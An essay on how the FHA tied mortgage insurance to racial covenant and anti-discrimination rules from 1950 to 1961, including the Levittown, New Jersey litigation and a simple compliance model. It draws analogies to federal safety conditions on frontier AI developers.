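# Tying federal money to private conduct: FHA mortgage insurance after Shelley v. Kraemer and safety conditions on AI developers

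## The basic terms: mortgage insurance, racial covenants, compute and funding conditions

A funding condition is a requirement for receiving or keeping public money, insurance, a contract or another public benefit. Governments use such conditions to influence conduct that they have not outlawed or cannot outlaw. Anyone can refuse the condition, but they then give up the benefit.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934, insured private lenders against loss on approved mortgages, and many builders of ordinary family homes came to depend on that insurance. Between 1950 and 1962 the federal government attached rules against racial discrimination to the insurance, slowly and in stages. Federal agencies now write terms about conduct into their dealings with artificial intelligence (AI) companies. It is an open question whether such terms could get the companies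 that build the most powerful AI systems to follow safety practices, and the well-documented history of FHA insurance is one place to look for evidence.

### How FHA insurance worked

Before the 1930s, an American family buying a house usually needed about half the price in cash. *The American Mortgage in Historical and International Context* (Green and Wachter, 2005) describes loans that typically ran five to ten years, mostly at a variable rate, with the whole principal due at the end. A borrower who could not pay it off then had to find a new loan. Families without half the price took out second and third loans on the same house, at 18 to 20 percent interest according to *The FHA Single Family Insurance Program* (2012), a history from HUD, the federal housing department that now contains FHA. However, the economic historians Fishback, Rose and Snowden, quoted in Financial History's *Financing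 the American Dream* (2015), note that some lenders already offered long loans with gradual repayment.

This system broke down in the Depression. House values fell by half, lenders refused to renew loans as they came due, and foreclosures ran at about 250,000 a year between 1931 and 1935. Builders had started 937,000 new homes in 1925, but Green and Wachter report that they started 93,000 in 1933. Congress passed the National Housing Act in June 1934 mainly to revive private credit and the building trades.

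FHA insured home loans that families took from banks, life insurance companies and mortgage companies. It did not lend money or build houses itself. The lender applied to a local FHA office, whose staff appraised the property and checked the borrower's ability to pay. If the office approved the loan, FHA insured it and the borrower paid a small premium. If the borrower later defaulted, FHA repaid the lender the remaining debt. It still does so today, as the Congressional Research Service's *FHA-Insured Home Loans* (2015) explains.

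Because the government bore the risk of default, lenders could accept much smaller down payments. The first FHA contracts required 20 percent down. By 1949 the minimum on the cheapest new houses was 5 percent, with thirty years to repay. The Federal Housing Administration's annual report for that year (1950) describes a typical new house worth $8,502 with a mortgage of $7,143, to be repaid over about 23 years at $55.59 a month. The $1,359 difference was about a third of the typical buyer's yearly income of $3,880. A down payment of half the price, the norm before the FHA, would have been more than a full year's income.

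The insurance also cost little to provide. By the end of 1949, FHA had insured 1.66 million mortgages under its main home program, and lenders had taken over the house in only 5,647 cases.

Builders did not receive the insurance themselves, but they gained a great deal from it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Housing* (1961), a report by a federal fact-finding body, quotes a court that said a builder with FHA backing could "count on his market" and did not have to build first and hope that buyers would find a willing lender. The FHA also gave builders a reason to seek its approval before construction. In 1949 it allowed repayment over 25 or 30 years on houses it had approved in advance, but only 20 years on others.

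FHA attached conditions to its mortgage insurance from the beginning. It insured a lender only if the loan had a fixed rate, a long term and full repayment by installments, and only if the house and borrower met national standards, according to Szymanoski (2014), in *The Federal Housing Administration*. The standards could be very detailed. In 1938 a relative of one frustrated buyer wrote to President Roosevelt that an FHA inspector wanted nine locust posts in a Virginia cellar jacked up and a copper sheet placed under them to keep out termites. The family apparently complied, and the loan eventually went through. So when the government later considered a condition about race, it was considering a new use of an established method.

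From 1944 the Veterans Administration (VA) ran a similar but smaller program, guaranteeing part of veterans' home loans on even easier terms than FHA's. A mortgage with neither FHA insurance nor a VA guarantee is a conventional loan.

### Racial covenants and *Shelley v. Kraemer*

A racial covenant is a clause recorded against a property that bars people of specified races from buying or occupying it. Racial covenants spread after 1917, when the Supreme Court struck down city ordinances that assigned blocks by race. According to HistoryNet, owners and developers then turned to private agreements to segregate housing.

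In 1911, thirty of the thirty-nine owners along a stretch of Labadie Avenue in St. Louis signed the covenant at issue in Shelley v. Kraemer. It barred anyone "not of the Caucasian race" from occupying their property for fifty years. Black families already owned five parcels in the district and had lived on one of them since 1882. In August 1945 the Shelleys, a Black couple who did not know of the agreement, bought a house there. Other owners sued in October to keep them out and take away their title. The trial judge refused because some owners had never signed, but Missouri's highest court reversed that decision and ordered enforcement. In a companion case from Detroit, a Michigan court had given a Black family ninety days to leave a house it owned and occupied.

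The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) reversed both state courts by six votes to none. Three justices took no part, according to HistoryNet because they owned homes with covenants on them. The Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection restrains states, not private persons, so a racial covenant does not violate it as long as people keep to it voluntarily. But a court order is an act of the state. Willing owners had sold to willing buyers, and only the state courts' power kept the buyers from their homes. By using that power to enforce racial restrictions, the states had denied the buyers equal protection. The white owners seeking enforcement argued that the courts would enforce a covenant against white buyers just as readily. The justices answered that equal protection is an individual right, which a state cannot satisfy by imposing inequality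 on everyone.

People could therefore still lawfully write, sign and honor covenants. In 1961 the Commission on Civil Rights found covenants still in widespread use. Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, refused to sign one when he bought a house in Washington that February. Sellers could also discriminate without a covenant. In Grosse Pointe, Michigan, brokers and property owners scored prospective buyers on a points system. Most buyers needed 50 points to pass, but people of Polish descent needed 55 and Jewish buyers 85. The system excluded Black and Asian buyers altogether.

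*Shelley* did not apply to that kind of conduct, and Congress had passed no law against it by 1961. The federal government did control the terms of its own insurance, but it had not used them well. FHA's underwriting manual had for years contained a model racial covenant.

### Frontier developers, compute and safety practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centers and processing time. Some developers own much of their compute, while others rent it from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Safety practices are measures such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), reporting incidents and admitting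 outside evaluators. The government can ask for such practices in its own contracts with a developer. It can also try to act through an intermediary with a flow-down clause, which a contractor must in turn impose on its subcontractors or suppliers. Developers need compute to do business, roughly as builders needed mortgage credit. The comparison is limited because the federal government insured FHA loans, whereas private firms sell most compute to each other without a federal guarantee.

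### When a recipient complies

A simple model helps in comparing such different cases. Suppose that a recipient cares only about money. It complies with a condition when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the government finds a breach and punishes it, and L is the loss from exclusion.

C includes whatever the recipient expects to lose, whether or not the expectation is sound. For a builder in the 1950s, this was mainly the loss of white customers who might avoid a racially mixed development. The Commission on Civil Rights observed that builders often acted on what they believed their buyers and bankers thought. For an AI developer, C might be the cost of testing, a delayed release, or lost revenue from a use it has to turn down.

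p is the chance that the agency learns of a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. An agency that discovers 80 percent of breaches but punishes one in twenty of those has a p of 4 percent. The chance of acting is often the lower of the two, because excluding a violator also hurts the agency. In its report for 1949, FHA celebrated a record volume of insurance and said that the program's success "depends on the cooperation given by private enterprise". An agency in that position will hesitate to turn away a large builder.

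L needs the most care because it depends on the recipient's alternatives. A recipient that loses the benefit can do without it and lose its full value, B, or turn to the next best source of money or compute and bear the extra cost, S. It will choose the smaller loss, so L is the smaller of B and S. A benefit can therefore be very valuable to its recipients and still give the government little leverage, if they can buy something nearly as good elsewhere. Substitutes also change over time. The private mortgage insurers of the 1920s had failed in the Depression, and for two decades a lender who wanted protection against default had little choice but the FHA or the VA. The modern private insurance business started in 1957, according to Green and Wachter, and builders' alternatives improved from then on.

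In an invented example, a builder plans a development with FHA insurance, which adds $200,000 in profit compared with having no such financing. Conventional loans could replace it, but slower sales and lower prices would cost the builder an extra $150,000. The government requires the builder to sell to buyers of any race, which the builder expects to cost $40,000. A breach has a one in two chance of being punished.

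| Invented case | B | S | L | p | p × L | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 0.5 | $75,000 | $40,000 | Complies |
| Cheap substitute | $200,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0.5 | $30,000 | $40,000 | Breaches |
| Weak enforcement | $200,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | 0.1 | $15,000 | $40,000 | Breaches |

The builder complies at the starting point. Then conventional lenders lower the down payments they require, and S drops to $60,000. The rule and its enforcement are unchanged, but the expected penalty is now $30,000 and the condition fails. In the last row, the substitute is as expensive as it was at the start, but the condition fails because the agency punishes only one breach in ten.

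The two failures need different remedies. With the expensive substitute, any p above about 27 percent (C divided by L) would restore compliance, so hiring more investigators and being ready to suspend builders could solve the problem. With the cheap substitute, p would have to exceed 67 percent. If S fell below $40,000, enforcement could not restore compliance, because even certain exclusion would cost the builder less than complying.

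The builder could also refuse openly and switch to conventional loans. That costs L for certain, while a quiet breach costs L only with probability p, so in this model cheating is never more expensive than leaving. The model omits fines and prosecution for false statements, which would make cheating more expensive and lead some recipients to leave instead. It also omits motives other than money. Some recipients obey a rule simply because it is the rule, and others will pay a good deal to resist one. The model is best used to find the weak point in a condition, not to predict what a particular company will do.

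### Reach

The reach of a funding condition is the share of the conduct at issue that it covers. Reach must be tested separately from compliance, because every recipient can comply with a condition that covers little of that conduct. Builders started 989,000 privately financed homes outside farms in 1949, and FHA inspected 360,293 of them, or 36.4 percent, the highest number in the agency's history. Even a perfectly enforced rule on all of those homes would have left out nearly two-thirds of that year's new private housing, along with all existing houses. If only half of the covered builders had obeyed, the rule would have governed about 18 percent of new homes.

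The choice of denominator matters as much for AI, where coverage can be measured as a share of developers or of the models people use. There are few frontier developers, so a condition in a handful of federal contracts could bind most of them, whereas no single rule bound most of the thousands of American homebuilders. But a contract may govern only the version of a model that the government buys. In that case, the condition could cover almost none of the models that everyone else uses, even though it bound nearly every developer.

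## The 1950 rule against insuring homes with new racial covenants

FHA promoted racial covenants for most of its first fifteen years, before it stopped insuring homes with new ones in 1950. Its appraisers used the agency's Underwriting Manual to decide which houses were safe to insure. In the 1938 edition, FHA advised that a neighborhood would remain stable only if its houses "continue to be occupied by the same social and racial groups". It recommended covenants to keep out "inharmonious racial groups" and supplied a model covenant for developers to copy.

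Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of American race relations, describes how FHA encouraged racial covenants. Appraisers considered whether a property was protected from "adverse influences", a term that covered factories, poorer residents and people of other races. Where land was still mostly empty, they could look for covenants over the whole tract, which FHA considered the "surest protection". Developers wanted FHA's backing, so they usually took its advice. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights concluded that a covenant became "almost a prerequisite" of FHA insurance. FHA also generally classed land as undesirable once a Black or Mexican American buyer had acquired the land next to it, so an owner who sold to a Black family could make it harder for the neighbors to sell.

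FHA kept this policy through the Second World War. Public housing agencies provided about 84,000 homes for Black war workers and their families, while FHA's larger program of private war housing provided 15,000.

In 1947, after criticism from various groups, FHA issued a new edition of the manual that did not mention race directly. It referred instead to "user groups" and "incompatible groups", and advised appraisers that a change from one group to another did not necessarily add risk. One chapter of the Commission's report says FHA also stopped recommending covenants in this edition, but another attributes the removal of the model covenant to *Shelley*. If the 1947 date is right, FHA stopped recommending covenants before the Supreme Court ruled, but it went on insuring houses that had them.

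### From *Shelley* to the announcement

The Supreme Court decided *Shelley* on May 3, 1948. FHA took 19 months to announce a rule of its own.

Some of the pressure on the housing agencies came from their own staff. Hirsch (2005), in *The Last And Most Difficult Barrier*, a history of federal housing policy, describes the Racial Relations Service, a group of Black advisers in the housing agencies under Frank Horne. In the 1930s the advisers had worked within segregation, seeking a fair share of housing and jobs for Black people. By the end of the war they were proposing that the government refuse to pay for any segregated housing, and *Shelley* gave them some hope of success. But they had little power. In 1949, FHA had five racial relations advisers of its own for 120 field offices. Their job was to find out how many minority families wanted homes in an area and to interest builders in selling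 to them.

On February 18, 1949, FHA told its field offices not to reject an application merely because the occupants might affect how buyers saw nearby properties. The instruction applied "regardless of whether or not it is in violation of restrictive covenant", according to the *Third Annual Report* (1950) of the Housing and Home Finance Agency, FHA's parent agency. A Black family could thus apply for insurance on a house whose covenant barred them from living there. FHA also reported that year that race made no difference to how mortgages performed when it applied the same standards to everyone, which undercut the financial argument for the old policy.

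On December 2, 1949, Solicitor General Philip Perlman, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, announced the covenant rule in a speech in New York. Time magazine compared the policy to dynamite and reported that President Truman had ordered it. The magazine said that FHA would no longer insure loans on homes that were going to be restricted by race, and that this might affect a third of all new housing. It added that Congress had not asked for this reform when it passed the housing law.

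FHA's commissioner, Franklin Richards, described the rule very differently. On December 3, The Charlotte News (1949) reported his assurance that it would apply only in rare instances and would do little in practice to limit covenants. The two accounts are compatible, because the rule covered many houses but Richards expected FHA would seldom have to refuse anyone.

### The terms of the rule

FHA amended its regulations on December 12, 1949, and the amendments took effect on February 15, 1950. They barred insurance on any property with a covenant restricting its use or occupancy by race, creed or color, if the covenant was recorded after that effective date and before the insured mortgage was recorded.

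The borrower also had to promise not to record such a restriction, or sign any agreement, lease or deed that imposed one, until the loan was paid off or the insurance ended. The mortgage contained the same promise, and if the borrower broke it, the lender could demand the whole unpaid balance at once.

The rule had large exemptions. FHA ignored covenants already in effect on February 15, so developers had nine weeks after the amendment to record new ones on land where they planned to build later. The rule also did not apply to mortgages that FHA had already insured or promised to insure. Such a promise, called a commitment, covered a particular property and could run for a year if the house was not yet built. A builder who obtained one in early February 1950 could still record a covenant and receive the insurance months later.

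The VA adopted the same cutoff date, as JTA's *Federal Aid to Be Barred from Housing Projects Stipulating Restrictive Covenants* (1949) reported that December. Unlike the FHA, the VA would still back a loan on a house with a new racial covenant, but if the borrower defaulted, the lender lost the right to hand the house over to the VA. The VA expected prudent lenders to refuse such loans.

None of these terms required anyone to sell to a Black buyer. In 1951, a builder could have put up 500 houses on land without covenants and told the sales staff to turn away every Black applicant. If each white buyer signed the required promise and kept it, FHA could have insured all 500 mortgages without anyone breaking the rule.

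Cases like this occurred on a large scale. The Commission on Civil Rights found that huge FHA-insured projects had been built with an acknowledged policy of excluding Black people. Throughout the early 1950s, FHA held that builders and lenders should be entirely free to decide who could buy or rent. In its report for 1949, it had even reassured the building industry that it was asking for no special concessions to minority groups, only that builders give them the same consideration as others.

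FHA could probably have done more under existing law. In *Johnson v. Levitt & Sons*, Black plaintiffs asked a federal court to stop FHA and the VA from backing mortgages in a development that refused to sell to them. The judge indicated that the agencies probably had the power to prevent such discrimination, but declined to order them to use it. A California court went further in *Ming v. Horgan*, holding that a Black buyer had a constitutional right not to face discrimination from a builder whose houses had FHA and VA backing.

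### Who could buy federally backed homes in the 1950s

FHA did not know how many Black families its insurance reached, because it did not record borrowers' race. It also did not know how many nonwhite families lived in the projects it listed as open to all races. It gave the Commission two reasons for not recording race. Some people who wanted racial statistics also wanted race kept off the application forms, so that staff could not use it against an applicant. FHA had also once tried to compile figures but gave up, because it had too few staff and could not easily get the information from lenders. Its commissioner in 1961 believed the agency could collect such figures over time if it decided to put race on the forms.

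The available figures therefore come from outside estimates, local counts and a national housing survey:

| Homes | Share for minority or nonwhite families | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New FHA-insured homes in the US, 1946–1959 | Under 2% available to them (estimate) | |
| About 200,000 new FHA and VA homes, San Francisco Bay Area, 1950–1958 | Under 1.5% sold to them | 10% of the area's population |
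| 68,000 FHA-insured units, Baltimore district | Under 3% built for them | |
| 2.98 million homes with VA loans in the US, 1956 | 2.9% had a nonwhite head of household | About 7.5% of veterans in 1955 |

The national FHA estimate is the broadest, but it is weak evidence about the 1950 rule because it starts four years before the rule took effect. The Baltimore figure is also weak evidence, since most of the 1,800 units for nonwhite families there came from a program for low-cost war housing.

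The Bay Area count is more useful because it covers a period almost entirely after the rule. Builders put up 325,000 houses there between 1950 and 1958, about 200,000 with FHA or VA help. Fewer than 3,000 of those went to nonwhite buyers. If nonwhite families had bought in proportion to their share of the population, they would have bought about 20,000.

Lower incomes explain only part of that gap. Minority families were also often confined to older districts where houses did not meet FHA standards, and communities did not make good land available for new ones. Even in the VA program, which had easier terms than FHA's, nonwhite veterans had less than half their proportionate share of the loans made to veterans. Horne, an adviser inside the agencies, complained that a growing Black middle class could afford good housing but was "virtually excluded" from new FHA and VA developments.

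The covenant rule also did not stop lenders from refusing Black borrowers. In 1954 Congress set up the Voluntary Home Mortgage Credit Program, which circulated applications for FHA and VA loans among cooperating lenders. Applicants had to show that at least two lenders had already turned them down. In its first six and a half years, the program placed 10,197 loans with minority borrowers. By comparison, FHA insured more than 250,000 mortgages under its main home program in 1949 alone.

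These figures show that very few federally backed homes went to Black families in the years after February 1950. None of them compares the same area before and after that date, so they cannot show how much difference the rule made. The Commission judged in 1961 that the covenant policy had "not had a great effect in securing equal housing opportunity".

### What happened when courts stopped enforcing covenants

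The rule would have mattered more if covenants had kept much of their power after *Shelley*. *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination* (Sood and Ehrman-Solberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much that power depended on the courts. It covers Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis. Five people had gone through every sales deed and subdivision map there from 1900 to 1960 and found 21,973 racial covenants, which Sood and Ehrman-Solberg matched to present-day lots.

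Sood and Ehrman-Solberg compared covenanted neighborhoods with one another. A simple comparison with areas that had no covenants would mislead, because developers chose where to use them. They recorded most covenants in middle-class and lower-middle-class areas, especially in suburbs just outside Minneapolis. Developers often divided up land and recorded covenants long before anyone built on it. The delay averaged 14 years for covenanted houses finished between 1940 and 1960. As a result, some neighborhoods filled up while courts would still enforce their covenants, and similar ones did so just after *Shelley*.

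The study covers census blocks where at least half the houses had covenants and at least half dated from 1940 to 1960. It compares blocks within the same census tract by the share of covenanted houses that builders had started or finished by 1948. Blocks with high and low shares had similar soil, distance from downtown, 1940 incomes, and 1940 racial makeup.

The results below are for an increase of about 34 percentage points in that share, which is one standard deviation.

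| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Floor area of new houses | 3.2% larger |
| Distance to the nearest interstate highway | 53 meters farther (average 1,041) |
| Democratic vote for Congress, 1964 | 1.9 points lower (average 54) |
| Black share of residents, 1980–2020 | 0.6 points lower (13–24% of the average) |
| House values, 2010–2019 | 3.1–4.4% higher |

Court enforcement therefore seems to have mattered. Neighborhoods that formed with enforceable covenants became whiter and more expensive, and stayed that way for decades after the covenants lost their legal force. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg attribute this persistence to houses and roads that are hard to change, and to residents who stay for years and attract similar neighbors. But the effect on racial makeup was small in absolute terms, because few Black people lived in these areas whether or not the covenants were enforceable.

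Every neighborhood in the comparison had covenants, so the comparison cannot show how much segregation an unenforceable covenant still caused on its own. It also sets older houses against newer ones, so other changes around 1948 could have affected the results. The economists therefore kept to a narrow range of years, and they found no difference in lot sizes, which developers had fixed before construction. However, the FHA and the building industry began a national campaign for cheaper homes in January 1949, which could account for some of the difference in floor area.

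The study's data suggest that FHA's rule covered few covenants in Hennepin County, though the study does not test the rule. Developers and owners had recorded virtually all the county's covenants by 1948, and FHA ignored covenants that old, even on a house built in 1955. Only 12,941 of the 89,050 houses completed in the county between 1940 and 1960 ever had a racial covenant, so even a ban that included old covenants would have affected only about one house in seven. Richards's prediction that the rule would rarely apply looks right for Hennepin County, though other counties may have differed.

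### Conditions on documents and conditions on conduct

FHA chose a condition that was easy to check. People record covenants in public land records, where an FHA office or a lender can look for them. A refusal to sell leaves no such record, and a salesman can say the house has gone to someone else. To police refusals, FHA would have had to investigate complaints, send test buyers, or at least count buyers by race.

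By 1950, a developer who gave up new covenants also lost only a clause that no court would enforce, and could still turn the same buyers away at the sales office. The cost of complying (C in the earlier model) was therefore close to zero, so almost any penalty would have been enough. This helped FHA, because the penalty for a later breach was weak. Only the lender could call in the loan, and a lender who was receiving regular payments had little reason to do so. Widespread compliance would be almost no evidence that Black families could buy the houses.

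A funding condition that bars a document can work well when people need that document to do the harm. If FHA had refused to insure covenanted houses in 1938, it would have denied its support to a restriction that neighbors could still enforce in court. After *Shelley*, courts could no longer enforce racial covenants, so developers gave up much less by leaving them out.

Safety conditions on AI developers could fail in the same way. An agency can confirm in a few minutes that a developer has published a policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities. But it needs access to the company, and people who understand the work, to learn whether the developer ran the tests properly and whether it delayed a release when the results were bad. A condition that requires only a published policy would be easy to meet and might change very little.

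The best defense of the 1950 rule is that it ended the federal government's endorsement of racial covenants. FHA gave a similar reason at the time, saying that government support for covenants was contrary to public policy after *Shelley*. In 1938, a builder who wanted to sell to families of any race risked losing FHA insurance. When FHA announced the new rule, it also said that a neighborhood's racial composition would no longer affect eligibility, so such a builder could now get the same insurance as any other.

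In 1951 FHA said it would sell and manage its repossessed housing without segregation. In 1952, when it planned housing for nonwhite defense workers, it told field offices to give some preference to projects open to all races over all-minority ones. By 1961 it listed 58 open projects it had insured.

These gains depended on builders who wanted to sell to Black families, and few builders did. Fifty-eight projects is a small number for an agency that had insured mortgages on nearly six million homes. The public also probably still believed that the government endorsed segregation. A witness in Los Angeles told the Commission that people accepted segregation partly because they knew the government was still a partner in it, through the builders whose mortgages it backed.

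Support within the government weakened as well. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration put Albert Cole, a former Kansas congressman who had voted against the Housing Act of 1949, in charge of FHA's parent agency. Hirsch recounts that within weeks Cole removed Horne as racial relations adviser and turned the post into a political appointment. FHA still announced in 1954 that it would take "active steps" to encourage open projects, but it left the work to its local directors. The Detroit director hired Black staff at every level of his office and could show the Commission considerable success in promoting open projects. The Cleveland director said his office had taken no positive steps.

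## FHA's agreements with the states and Levittown, New Jersey, 1958–1960

In the mid-1950s some states began to outlaw the refusals to sell that FHA's covenant rule had not covered. In 1955 New York barred private owners from discriminating when they sold or rented homes with FHA or VA financing, and a year later it gave enforcement to its State Commission Against Discrimination. In 1957 FHA agreed to stop doing business with builders who broke New York's law while selling federally insured houses, and it later made the same promise to other states.

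By 1961 FHA had agreements with California, Colorado, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Oregon and Washington, and with the cities of New York and Pittsburgh, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. None of these states was in the South. Where a state had no law against housing discrimination, FHA still let builders turn away anyone they chose.

The reach of the state laws often depended on federal insurance. California, Washington and, until September 1961, New Jersey regulated private housing only if it had public assistance such as an FHA-insured loan. A builder in these states who switched to conventional loans could avoid both the state law and FHA's penalty.

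### How a suspension was supposed to work

FHA's commissioner, Norman Mason, explained the procedure in an April 1957 letter to the head of the agency's New York office. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reprinted the letter in 1959. FHA attached a sticker about the state law to every application for insurance, so that builders could not claim not to know about it. A buyer who was refused could complain to the state commission, which investigated and held a public hearing. If the commission upheld the complaint, it notified the local FHA director.

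The director then checked that the loan was an FHA loan and that the builder had known about the sticker, and reviewed the facts again. By 1961 FHA was holding an informal hearing at this stage. The director could suspend the builder only after concluding that the violation was willful and that the builder had not promptly taken the corrective steps the director suggested.

When FHA suspended a builder, it stopped processing the builder's future applications, apparently only in the state concerned. Homes that already had insurance kept it. FHA could resume processing once the state commission reported that the builder had corrected the violation.

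A builder could therefore discriminate for two years, lose at the state hearing, agree to sell to everyone and face no penalty from FHA. In the earlier model, a builder who discriminates loses L. Under the agreements, a builder risked that loss only by continuing to discriminate after the state's finding, so one who was willing to comply eventually had no financial reason to comply sooner.

### Levittown, New Jersey

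The construction firm Levitt and Sons planned to build about 16,000 homes in Burlington County, New Jersey, over five to seven years. Early in 1958, newspapers quoted its head, William Levitt, as saying that the firm would sell only to white buyers and that these buyers could get FHA-insured mortgages. Sales began in June. Soon afterward two Black applicants, Willie James and Franklin Todd, complained to the state's Division Against Discrimination that the firm had refused to sell to them because of their race.

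The firm challenged the Division's authority. In a state appeals court, Judge Price described the basic issue as whether the law covered the developer at all. Levitt's lawyers argued that a law limited to publicly assisted housing singled out some builders arbitrarily, and that Congress had left the states no room to regulate FHA housing. The New Jersey Supreme Court heard the case in December 1959 and ruled for the state on February 9, 1960, in an opinion by Burling, *Levitt and Sons, Incorporated v. Division Against Discrimination* (1960). The firm appealed again. In a brief order dated June 13, *Levitt & Sons, Inc., v. Division Against Discrimination* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal because it raised no substantial federal question.

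FHA went on insuring Levittown mortgages the whole time:

| Date | Stage of the dispute | FHA-insured homes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | Sales begin, and the two complaints follow | |
| June 10, 1959 | State still has no valid finding | 1,265 |
| November 1959 | Firm and state agree to a consent order | About 2,100 |
| March 1960 | Levitt says he will sell to Black families | Over 2,400 |
| June 1960 | Litigation ends | About 2,700 |

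Under the consent order, the state could require the firm to stop discriminating as soon as the courts held that the law applied. Levitt announced its policy change the month after the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled, and described it as voluntary. State law was probably the main reason for the change. The firm may also have worried about losing FHA insurance once the state had a valid finding, but FHA had not investigated the firm or taken any step toward suspending it.

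By March 1960 the firm had sold only about 15 percent of the planned town, so the state's victory could still affect most of the sales. But few developments took five years or more to build. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had warned in 1959 that a builder would probably have sold every home by the time a state agency decided a case. Suspension could then hurt only a builder who wanted FHA insurance for another project.

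Even a quick finding might have come too late for many Levittown buyers. By June 10, 1959, FHA had issued 4,451 conditional commitments there, more than the number of homes it had insured when the case ended a year later. Under Mason's letter, FHA could suspend only future applications. If FHA had honored the commitments already issued, suspending the firm that day might not have affected any of the homes FHA insured over the following year. The effect is uncertain, because commitments could expire and FHA might have treated each buyer's paperwork as a new application.

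Suspension would still have been a serious threat. About 11,500 of the planned homes had no commitment yet, and Levitt had told a House committee in March 1957 that "we are 100 percent dependent on the Government". He had some reason to exaggerate, because the legislators were considering a housing bill. But if he was even roughly right, the firm had no good substitute for federal backing, and L was very large.

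Between 1958 and 1960 that dependence gave FHA little influence over whom the firm sold to. Levitt could see that he would not be suspended before the state had a valid finding, and that he could still avoid suspension then by changing his policy. While the litigation lasted, the chance of punishment, p, was close to zero.

### No suspensions by 1961

As of 1961, FHA had never suspended a builder under these agreements. Neal Hardy, then its commissioner, said FHA knew of no builder who had failed to correct a violation after a valid finding.

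The lack of suspensions could mean that the threat worked. The VA had similar agreements with five states and had not suspended anyone either, but it told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that in a few cases it had considered suspension and the builder had then complied. Some builders may also have obeyed the state laws from the start and so would not appear in any count of cases.

Levittown is strong evidence that there were also long violations the record did not show. Hardy's statement was true of Levitt, who dropped his whites-only policy before FHA would have had to act, but by then he had sold more than 2,400 insured homes under it. To judge the agreements properly, FHA needed to know how many homes builders sold between each complaint and its correction, and who bought them, but it did not collect data on buyers' race.

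### Why FHA left the facts to the states

Mason, who had by then moved from FHA to run its parent agency, defended the policy at a conference with the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights on June 10, 1959. *Hearing Before the United States Commission on Civil Rights* (1959) records his exchange with George Johnson, a member of the Commission. Johnson asked whether FHA would keep helping a builder who openly defied state law. Mason replied that Levitt had not advertised an all-white project and that newspapers had merely quoted him. He thought the quotation was probably accurate, but said that nobody had established this and that Levitt had rights until someone did. Johnson asked whether Levitt could go on receiving federal help while he delayed the case in court, and Mason agreed that he could.

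Mason also had a tactical reason. While he was still FHA's commissioner, he had discussed Levittown with people interested in the problem, and they had decided that FHA would lose ground if it acted and then could not defend its action in court. He preferred to keep the agreements working in New York and other states where builders were not challenging the law. The risk was real because the New Jersey courts had not yet upheld the state's law. If FHA had acted and the courts had then struck the law down, it would have suspended a very large builder for breaking an invalid law.

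Another member, Theodore Hesburgh, worried that a builder could take the insured loans, fill the houses with white families, and then tell the government it was too late to move anyone out. He asked whether FHA could write a penalty into its agreement with the builder in advance. Mason answered that private lenders had put up the money and needed to know the insurance was final. FHA could not withdraw it once the mortgage was recorded. That is a good reason not to cancel insurance on homes families have already bought, but it does not explain why FHA could not refuse new commitments. Mason called an advance agreement worth exploring.

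Later in 1959, the Commission recommended that builders promise FHA in writing to obey state and city housing laws. It also recommended that FHA investigate possible violations itself and, if it found one, withdraw its help until the state agency or court reached a final decision. By 1961 FHA was considering the written promise but had rejected the investigations. Hardy told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that enforcing these laws was "a local responsibility" and that FHA should be neither a fact-finder nor a policing authority.

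There is a reasonable case for Hardy's position. The states had written the laws and set up agencies to hear complaints, and a separate federal inquiry could have reached a different answer on the same facts. A builder might also have gone out of business during a suspension and then won the state case. The VA similarly said that it did not want to duplicate the states' work.

But FHA enforced its own conditions with its own staff, who appraised the land, inspected the houses and judged whether borrowers could pay. It also did not fully defer to the states on discrimination. Its local directors reviewed the facts again before any suspension, so FHA could stop a penalty on its own judgment but could not start one.

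The VA's position was harder to defend. When a state found that a builder had discriminated against veterans, the VA treated this as an unfair marketing practice under a 1944 federal law. The Commission pointed out that a practice unfair to veterans under federal law should be unfair in every state. The VA's chief benefits director, Philip Brownstein, replied that there was a serious legal question whether the agency could suspend a builder whose conduct was lawful in the state.

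A safety condition for AI developers would have the same weakness if a federal agency agreed to stop buying from a developer only after a state regulator found a violation. The developer could keep its contracts while it challenged the regulator's authority. Levitt sold homes for about 21 months before announcing a change of policy, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. The agency could reduce the problem by reserving the right to pause new orders on its own evidence and giving the developer a prompt hearing, but it would then sometimes penalize a developer that the regulator later cleared.

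### Whether the courts could make FHA act

Black buyers had already tried to get the courts to impose a duty on FHA. In January 1955, lawyers from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, including Thurgood Marshall and Constance Baker Motley, sued Levitt's firm, FHA and the VA over an earlier Levittown in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. They argued that the project depended so heavily on federal help, and was under such extensive federal control, that the firm's refusals to sell to Black buyers were in effect the government's own acts. *Levitt Discrimination Case Hits Federal Court*, the Fund's press release about the suit, adds the argument that the firm had a monopoly on new construction in Levittown and so served the public much as a utility does.

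In March 1955, Chief Judge Kirkpatrick dismissed *Johnson v. Levitt & Sons*, although he thought FHA and the VA probably had the power to act. He accepted that the agencies' requirements affected many parts of the project, from its architecture to the loan terms. But the agencies imposed them to protect the government against losses, and he did not think this turned a private builder into a branch of the government. The buyers relied on a Supreme Court case about a public utilities commission in Washington, D.C. Kirkpatrick distinguished it because that commission had a legal duty to protect transit passengers. Congress had given FHA and the VA no comparable duty to home buyers, and he held that only Congress could impose one.

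The claim against the firm failed for other reasons. Claims under the federal civil rights statutes required the firm to have acted under state authority, which it had not. Other kinds of federal claims required at least $3,000 to be at stake, and the buyers had not shown that being able to buy a house at Levitt's asking price was worth that much to each of them. The ruling left them free to sue in Pennsylvania's state courts.

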